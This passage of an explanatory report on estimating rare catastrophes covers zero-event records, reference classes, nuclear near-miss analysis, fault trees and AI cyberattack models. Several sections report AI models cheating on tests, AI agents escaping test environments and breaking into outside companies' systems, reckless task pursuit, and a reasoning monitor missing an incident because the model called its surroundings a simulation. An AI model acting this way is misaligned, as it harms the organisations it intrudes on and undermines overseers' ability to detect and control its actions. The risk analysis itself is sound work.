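For AI models, the equivalent of a software update is a new release. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers one such release, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR judged the changes in scale and training too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It had found cheating in 19 test runs of Opus 4.6 and five of Opus 4.5, although its methods of looking for cheating were not identical.

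### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments between February and May 2026, and both times it based part of its conclusion on the absence of incidents after release. One, on sabotage, covered the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities.

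A few weeks without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that catastrophes are rare. One month without one gives an upper limit of 36 per year. METR's evidence was stronger because METR also looked for less serious warning signs, which should appear sooner and more often if a model is dangerous.

How much the absence of events counts as evidence depends on the danger. Several routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report involve delayed or hidden harm, such as planting security flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. A model that did these things successfully could still have a first month with no recorded incidents. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals during testing, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested.

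Monitoring more sessions lowers the upper limit that a record with no events can place on the event rate. If monitors check a random tenth of n sessions and find nothing, the upper limit is 30/n per session, ten times higher than if they had checked every session and found nothing. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%.

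The sabotage report also relied on a zero from a small survey. None of 16 Anthropic employees believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could have believed it. METR noted that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

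The second review, METR (2026), examined the risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model from Anthropic, could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Anthropic rated this risk very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support the rating, partly because it relied on a staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what it had learned since the release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

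That lack of reports is more informative than a few months without a disaster, because people would probably notice and publicise such a model quickly. As an invented example, suppose a model that could automate a field had an 80% chance of producing public reports within three months, and one that could not had a 5% chance of producing mistaken ones. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had this ability would lower that to 2.3% after three months without reports. The absence of an early sign can therefore count for more than the absence of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic could not have used this evidence when it decided to release the model, because it came from the release.

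## Evidence from comparable events and near misses

When a catastrophe has never happened, assessors can use records of other events to estimate its likelihood. They can use a base rate, which is how often catastrophes in a chosen reference class have happened. They can also study precursors, which are smaller incidents or near misses that share some of the steps leading to the catastrophe. Both methods require assessors to judge how closely the recorded events resemble the catastrophe.

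### Borrowing a rate from past catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to find the events that killed the largest shares of humanity. Eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is about 0.02 per year, or once in 50 years, which falls in band 2 of the example scale. For events that kill at least 10%, he estimates a rate of 0.002 per year, or once in 500 years, which falls in band 1.

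Those two rates fit a simple rule, in which a death toll ten times as large is a tenth as frequent. Steinhardt found that the rule already overestimates how often events kill 0.1% of humanity, predicting 0.2 a year when the actual rate is about 0.08. It can't be used for the running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, or about one person in eight million, because it would predict 1,600 events of that size a year.

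The estimated frequency also depends on the period chosen. Steinhardt's wider list includes every event that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. It has nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century, or about one event every three years (band 3). The second half has one of each, or about one event every 17 years (band 2). An assessor who thinks better food production and fewer large wars have made the world safer would use the later figure, while one who expects the peace to break down might prefer the earlier one.

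Steinhardt's history also supports two conclusions about AI. No new technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale by itself, so an assessor who treats AI as one more invention has a reason to stay near the historical rate. But past catastrophes often involved organisms that copied themselves and adapted quickly, or groups of people who coordinated to gain land or power. AI systems can be copied, can adapt to new data and may learn to coordinate, so Steinhardt thinks they share worrying properties with these earlier causes.

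For the running example, a closer reference class would be accidents and attacks outside war that killed at least 1,000 people. Suppose an assessor finds ten in the past 50 years, a rate of one every five years from all causes. If AI causes or enables one in ten future disasters of this size, an AI disaster will happen about once in 50 years (band 2). If the share is one in 100, the rate is once in 500 years (band 1). The assessor can't estimate that share from the past disasters, because AI played no part in them.

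### Reference classes for an AI takeover

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff compared several reference classes for a more extreme event involving superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is more capable than people in every area. The paper gives separate estimates of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would control. The table shows the extinction estimates for a 50-year period, with each average converted to a constant yearly rate.

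| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average | Equivalent frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out when a much more capable species arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | Once in 720 years |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | Once in 1,200 years |
| Products with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | Once in 2,200 years |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | Once in 70,000 years |
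| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | Once in 930,000 years |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, but all five are in band 1. Within a class, the result also depends on what the assessor counts and on the method of averaging. The first row includes the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their territory and island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. Its arithmetic mean is 6.7%, but its geometric mean, which gives very small estimates more influence, is 0.5%.

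No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimated chance of extinction from the next one depends on a prior and on the number of past inventions. With the prior that Freitas-Groff used, the chance is 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions that did not cause extinction. A list of 81 threatening inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping the same inventions into about seven categories gives about 6%.

Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six. The estimates for AI's share of resources were much higher, at 5% to 60%, partly because governments and companies already control a large share of the world's assets and could count as more intelligent than any individual. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and some of the figures need checking. For example, the geometric mean for harm from AI systems so far is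 0.139%, which is higher than the largest estimate in that class.

Critics of this method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits its conclusion. Freitas-Groff replies that the comparison at least shows which analogy a person must accept to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who thinks extinction is likely has to rely mainly on what humans did to other species. Identifying the analogy makes the disagreement easier to examine, but it doesn't solve the reference class problem.

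### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers use evidence more closely related to the system they are assessing. A reactor's core contains its fuel, which can melt if cooling fails. Core damage is very rare, but pumps, valves and generators fail much more often, usually without serious consequences because other equipment still works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident sequence precursor programme uses these failures to estimate how often core damage will happen.

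Analysts begin with the reports that plant operators file after equipment failures and other unusual events. For each one, they take the plant as it was at the time, including anything that was broken, and estimate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed. They use event trees, which are diagrams of the different ways an accident could unfold. They then add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years, where one reactor running for a year counts as one. If incident i had a chance pᵢ of becoming core damage, and the reports cover T reactor-years, the estimated rate is

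(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/T.

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 500 reactor-years without core damage but has 65 precursors.

| Number of incidents | Chance that each would have become core damage | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 65 | | 0.20 |

The estimated rate is 0.2/500, or once in 2,500 reactor-years. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of core damage, gives an upper limit of about once in 167 reactor-years, so the precursors add a lot of information. But one incident contributes half of the total. If another analyst gave that incident a 30% chance of leading to core damage instead of 10%, the estimated rate would double.

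Minarick and Kukielka published the programme's first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They reviewed about 19,400 reports from American plants between 1969 and 1979 and identified 169 precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the rate in the early American reactor study, which predicted one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years.

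The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, argued that Minarick and Kukielka's estimate was much too high. Later experience partly supports this. There has been about one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years worldwide, so their estimate was roughly 8 to 22 times too high for reactors in general. Part of the difference may be because reactors became safer, since operators changed their equipment and training after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The estimate also drew on that accident as well as near misses, because it fell within the period Minarick and Kukielka studied.

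Analysts can also count the same danger twice. Suppose core damage requires a power cut while the backup generator is broken. If a plant has ten power cuts and the generator is broken 1% of the time, the expected number of accidents is 0.1. An analyst could get this figure by treating each power cut as a precursor and estimating the chance that the generator was broken, or by treating each generator fault as a precursor and estimating the chance of a power cut during it. Adding the two results would wrongly give 0.2.

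A precursor can show where the next accident will start, even when there is no reliable rate. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

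### When near misses reassure people

People often take a near miss as a sign of safety. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including NASA staff, judged a fictional manager who had skipped a review and ignored an engineer's concern while building a spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version, failed because of a design flaw in another, and in a third survived the flaw because the spacecraft happened to be well aligned with the sun. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

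In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when a dust storm might damage it. Dillon and Tinsley gave them all the same odds of damage, but participants who learned that the rover had already come through storms undamaged were more willing to drive.

How a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported in 2012 that people took fewer precautions against a hurricane after hearing about earlier storms that had done no damage, but more if the description made clear how close the damage had come. Managers could therefore rate the same incident differently in a risk register depending on whether they read that "the safeguards worked" or that "only one safeguard was left".

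### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using computers, had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered some of OpenAI's internal systems.

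About two months before the disclosure, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. According to Axios, OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. This resembles the pattern in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, although it is not known whether the lack of serious harm up to then influenced the decision to continue the test.

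The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the test set-up had left a connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Meta has also reported that its models broke into real systems during testing.

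Anthropic published its next risk assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, roughly the danger that a model will act in seriously objectionable ways and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

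In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives a fuller account of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic concluded that its detailed arguments supported "very low", but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. This is reasonable, since a small chance of a high rate can dominate the average. Mowshowitz agrees with the change and points out that "very low" was hardly possible anyway. Anthropic had rated one part of the risk, models that somebody deliberately makes misaligned, as "low", so the total risk could not be lower than that.

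In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR, using only Anthropic's own document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes them as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

### Turning the incidents into a rate

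A precursor analysis of these break-ins would first have to define a catastrophe and how a break-in could lead to it. An agent entering outside systems without permission could be a precursor to a disaster at a hospital network or a power grid. It is much weaker evidence of whether a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon, so the resulting rate would cover only part of the running example.

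The analysis would also need a complete count of incidents. Reactor operators must report certain failures to the regulator, while most public information about the AI break-ins comes from the developers. OpenAI has reported further incidents during outside companies' tests of its models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported one in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step towards pooling evidence, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of its four incidents.

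Exposure is harder to define for AI agents than for reactors. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. In a later assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training, and found only four incidents of that severity, all already known, or one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because most of the extra transcripts came from situations where a break-in was unlikely. To predict break-ins in ordinary use, an analyst would need to know how often agents have both an open connection and a task that encourages an attack. The tests also ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

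The largest unknown is the chance that each incident would have become a catastrophe. For example, if there were five break-ins in one year and each had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to 1,000 deaths, the estimated rate of such catastrophes would be once in 20,000 years (band 1). If each had a one in 100 chance, the rate would be once in 20 years (band 2). The rating changes at a chance of one in 500, and nobody has published an estimate good enough to tell whether the actual chance is higher or lower than that.

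Anthropic has tested some of the steps by re-running its models from different points in the incidents to see whether they would stop. One research model had ended its attack after recognising that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the repeated runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic also tested its safeguards against the three incidents it studied in detail. The filters on one released model would have blocked all three. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious one, because the model had described its surroundings as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. These results provide evidence about the early steps, but there is no comparable evidence on how often a break-in would lead to deaths.

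The incidents are not independent. The same outside company built all four of Anthropic's tests, and one incident consisted of four runs against the same target. Correcting the shared error could prevent many future break-ins, although more capable models could find other ways out.

### Whether the incidents should raise or lower the estimate

A near miss shows both that one protection failed and that another held. How someone should change their estimate of the catastrophe's likelihood depends on which of these they expected.

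Two assessors can reason correctly from the same incident and move their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose both start with a 10% belief that AI agents are dangerous. If agents are dangerous, one break-in in ten leads to a disaster, and if they are not, one in 1,000 does. The first assessor thought a break-in this year was 80% likely if agents are dangerous and 20% likely if they are not. After a break-in without a disaster, Bayes' theorem raises this assessor's belief from 10% to 29%. The second assessor thought a break-in was 80% likely in either case, so only the absence of a disaster counts as evidence, and it lowers this assessor's belief to 9%.

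Much of the disagreement is about what caused the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, and was cautiously optimistic that better controls could deal with them. If the main cause was an open connection, closing it removes most of the danger. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic changed its view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Such tendencies could cause trouble wherever another safeguard fails. OpenAI found that its training may have strengthened similar behaviour by rewarding models that completed tasks in unintended ways.

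Some of the evidence is reassuring. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

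Mowshowitz is more concerned that nobody noticed for so long. Part of Anthropic's argument for a low rating is that it would detect seriously misaligned behaviour, yet it found these break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. This weakens that argument even if each incident was minor, because an assessor can no longer treat a lack of reported incidents as good evidence that none happened.

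Observers also disagreed about how much a few cases can show. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote at the end of July that the disclosures were becoming "something of a pattern". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued that two companies' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, although they do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Even this narrower conclusion means that a risk register can't describe break-ins by AI agents as "never heard of in the industry".

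## Estimating an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps

Decomposition means splitting an event into steps, estimating each step and combining the results. It gives assessors a figure for a catastrophe that has never happened, because some of the steps that would lead to it may have happened before. By 1975, for example, no American power reactor of the usual water-cooled type had melted down, but pumps, pipes and valves had failed many times. Assessors can still get the steps wrong, leave some out or combine them badly.

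### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large pipe in a reactor's cooling system breaks once in 1,000 years. The tree then has two branches. Either the emergency cooling works and the core survives, or it fails and the core melts. If the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, a broken pipe will lead to a melted core once in 100,000 years.

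The one in 100 comes from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of the emergency cooling and works backwards to its possible causes. Say the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a valve sticks. Each pump fails 5% of the time, so both fail 0.25% of the time if the failures are independent. The valve sticks 0.75% of the time. Either problem is enough to stop the cooling, so the total is 1%, minus a tiny amount for the times when both happen. Analysts multiply the probabilities of steps that must all happen, and add the probabilities of alternatives.

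Nobody has to have seen the whole cooling system fail. The analysts only need records of pumps and valves.

### The Reactor Safety Study

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts in 1957 to estimate the probability of an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

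The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, later estimated how often reactor fuel would melt. Sixty people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reactors of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above once in 67 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team estimated a rate of once in 20,000 reactor-years, about 300 times lower, so their confidence came almost entirely from the event and fault trees.

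The team used event trees to set out thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They had failure data for components and estimated how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. They calculated the number of deaths by combining possible releases of radioactivity with different weather and population patterns. The worst accident they reported would kill 3,300 people within a short time, and they gave it a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

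The team's figure implies one core melt every 200 years for 100 reactors (band 1 of the example scale) and one every 50 years for 400 equally safe reactors (band 2). The team warned against extending the figure to the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because they thought newer reactors would be safer.

Critics attacked the calculations. In its history of the project, the NRC says that limited data made the results uncertain and that the executive summary presented them too confidently. The agency set up an outside review in 1977, which concluded a year later that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties.

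### Comparing the study with later accidents

After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, several researchers estimated the rate of core damage by dividing the number of accidents by the years of reactor operation. The NRC collected their results, which range from about once in 10,000 reactor-years to once in 500. Much of the difference depends on which accidents and reactors they included. In 2011, the physicist Thomas Cochran counted 11 accidents, some of them at small early reactors. The NRC used only six from the list he published in 2012, leaving out the questionable ones.

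| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Core damage once in about | Compared with the 1975 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at Fukushima, among boiling-water reactors with similar containment | 1,900 | 630 reactor-years | 32 times as frequent |
| 11 at power reactors worldwide | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years | 15 times |
| Six: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 15,400 | 2,600 reactor-years | 8 times |
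| Three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one | 15,400 | 5,100 reactor-years | 4 times |

The last row reduces the six accidents to three. It counts Fukushima as one accident, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns there, and leaves out Fermi 1, a breeder reactor of a kind the study did not cover. If the study's rate had applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,400 reactor-years would have been about 4%. That is fairly strong evidence against applying the rate worldwide, but weaker evidence against the study itself, because the study covered American designs and only Three Mile Island had both one of those reactors and an American operator.

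The NRC objects to all such comparisons because they treat reactors as interchangeable. Detailed analyses of American plants alone give rates that differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have made major safety improvements. But Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, used Bayesian methods to compare the industry's predictions with the accident record and found that the record rules out those predictions with very high confidence. According to Raju, this holds for any reasonable assumption about how safety standards have varied over time and between regions.

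Rasmussen's team gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities in their charts of deaths and damage. If the same factor applies to core melts, the upper end of their range is once in 4,000 reactor-years. Only the last of the table's four rows falls within that range.

Even the list of accidents is open to dispute. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed one from published literature because no authoritative public record existed. It estimated a 14% chance of an accident at the highest level of the international severity scale in any given five-year period. That is about once in 33 years worldwide, or band 2.

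Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider estimates of the overall level of risk a notable weak point of this kind of analysis, and recommend using statistical experience alongside it. The method is better at estimating how often individual parts fail. The NRC found that component failure rates in two sets of American studies generally agreed with operating records, since pumps resemble one another much more than plants do. In some early guesses, experts even overestimated how often the events that start an accident, such as a loss of power, would happen.

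### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published similar calculations for cyberattacks that use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from amateur phishing to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. Each model multiplies four inputs:

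expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, if 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four inputs by half, the total would be about five times as large.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues split each attack into steps such as getting into a network, gaining more privileges and moving to other machines. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each step, they wanted the chance that an attacker who had completed the previous step would succeed.

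They first estimated all four inputs for attackers without useful AI. These baseline figures combined judgement with data from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. An expert reviewed each model and could correct its values. Figures for the chance of success at each step were especially scarce because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Murray and colleagues relied on judgement throughout to estimate the effect of AI. They described AI systems by the hardest tasks they could complete in two tests, one using hacking puzzles and the other real software flaws. No data connect scores on these tests to the number or success of real attacks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the connection for one model, of ransomware attacks against small businesses. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used estimates from a language model,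 and one expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine models. To divide the increase among the four inputs, Murray and colleagues compared logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, damage would rise eightfold, and a third of the increase would come from the number of attackers. The input that contributed most varied between models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

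The estimated damage fell in the models of espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also often narrower than the baseline ranges, which cut off some of the highest values and lowered the average. In the model that experts also estimated, they predicted much larger increases than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

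Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that the method handles extreme losses poorly. The experts gave ranges around the average damage, but a few rare attacks may account for much of that average. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, and 91% of it comes from the worst attack. An expert who pictures a typical attack will answer $1 million. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

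The running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, needs that kind of probability, but with deaths in place of dollars. Starting from a baseline is also a problem in this example. If no amateur hackers currently attack uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Someone therefore has to choose a number of attempts without an earlier figure to adjust.

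### The running example in three steps

Suppose people make five serious attempts a year to cause mass deaths with help from AI. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a working weapon, and a working weapon has a 2% chance of killing at least 1,000 people. The expected rate of attacks that kill at least 1,000 people is then 5 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.005 per year. These figures are illustrative, and so are the changes to them in the table.

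| Inputs | Attempts per year | Chance of a working weapon | Chance that it kills 1,000 people | Rate per year | Expected frequency | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third as large | 1.7 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.00019 | Once in 5,400 years | 1 |
| First estimate | 5 | 5% | 2% | 0.005 | Once in 200 years | 1 |
| Three times as large | 15 | 15% | 6% | 0.135 | Once in 7.4 years | 3 |

A threefold error is modest for inputs like these, but three such errors in the same direction change the result by a factor of 27. Errors in different directions partly cancel. Even so, multiplying best guesses can underestimate the average rate. If each input is equally likely to be correct, a third of the true value or three times the true value, and the errors are independent, the average rate is 0.015 per year, or once in 66 years, which is in band 2 rather than the band 1 given by the best guesses.

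### How the calculation can go wrong

The calculation above assumes that a group's chance of building a weapon is unrelated to its chance of using one effectively. Suppose instead that nine attempts in ten come from groups with no hope of success. The tenth comes from a skilled group with a 50% chance of building a working weapon and a 20% chance of killing 1,000 people with it. Averaged over all attempts, those chances are 5% and 2%, the same as before. But only skilled groups have working weapons, so the chance of killing 1,000 people with one should be 20%. The rate is then 0.05 per year, or once in 20 years, which is in band 2.

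Safety systems can fail together. If one in ten pump failures in the reactor example has a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flood, both pumps fail about 0.7% of the time, rather than the 0.25% expected if failures were independent. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study has an appendix on these "common mode failures". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such connections between failures.

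The cyberattack models make each step depend on the previous one, but they leave out how attackers and defenders react. A profitable attack attracts imitators, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their security. Murray and colleagues kept defences fixed and assumed that attackers could get around an AI system's safeguards. Both assumptions could make their estimates too high.

A missing pathway makes the total too low. Rasmussen's team said that nobody could prove the study included every accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. The study only briefly analyzed what the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama meant for risk, and analysts later built detailed models of fires. Years later, a French study found that core damage could in some conditions be about as frequent during shutdown or at low power as at full power, and American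 analysts began to study those periods too.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that pathways are harder to list for general-purpose AI systems, which do many things in many settings. The three-step calculation covers only one pathway, deliberate attacks with a weapon. If accidents and harmful actions by AI systems themselves each had the same rate of 0.005 per year, the three pathways combined would produce an event about once in 67 years, which is in band 2.

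Too many steps can make almost anything look improbable. If an assessor divides a disaster into ten steps and gives each a 60% chance, the product is 0.6%. If the true chance of each step is 80%, the product is 10.7%, or 18 times higher, although none of the ten estimates looks badly wrong. The list may also include unnecessary steps. Attackers can often try again or find another way, so a step belongs in the product only if failing at it ends the attempt. Murray and colleagues used this test to choose their steps, and no attack had more than 14.

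An argument that a system is safe becomes weaker as it depends on more uncertain claims. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in each supporting claim. If a safety argument depends on ten independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%.

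### When the argument itself may be flawed

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The calculation gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

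Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure that Rasmussen's team gave their worst accident. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The case where the argument is sound adds almost nothing, so the total is about 10,000 times the original figure. Ord and colleagues assume a smaller chance of a flaw, one in 1,000, and still get a total of about one in a million.

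A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors is probably higher. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important, even if the arithmetic is correct.

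Doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. With the same 1% chance of a flaw and the same one in 1,000 risk if there is one, the running example's rate of 0.005 per year falls slightly, to 0.00496.

The hardest input to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. An assessor might take it from a base rate, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. A second, independent argument helps more. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in 10,000, and the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in ten million. This calculation holds only if the arguments are independent, so it doesn't apply to two calculations that use the same list of accidents.

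### Writing scenarios before attaching numbers

*Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost, to reduce the number of missing pathways. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves events from the third category into the second. Decision-makers receive a summary of the underwriters' estimates, and the process repeats.

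The model for this is an exercise the US government runs for insurers that cover terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area affected. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack has happened.

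Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible, because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may find it too easy to believe. They also want scenarios to explain what causes the harm and what could limit it, so that underwriters can judge each link. They expect the method to curb both exaggerated fears and complacency, since some frightening ideas will look much less likely once someone has to write down how they would happen.

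Describing a scenario in detail helps more with estimating losses than with estimating probabilities. An insurer can look up which buildings stand near that corner in Atlanta, but the chance of a bomb at exactly that place and time is close to zero. An underwriter has to estimate the probability of the whole group of similar attacks that the scenario represents, which requires deciding which attacks belong in the group. If the groups for two scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice. In the insurance exercise, insurers are told to assume that the bomb has gone off, so the exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses.

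### Problems that are still open

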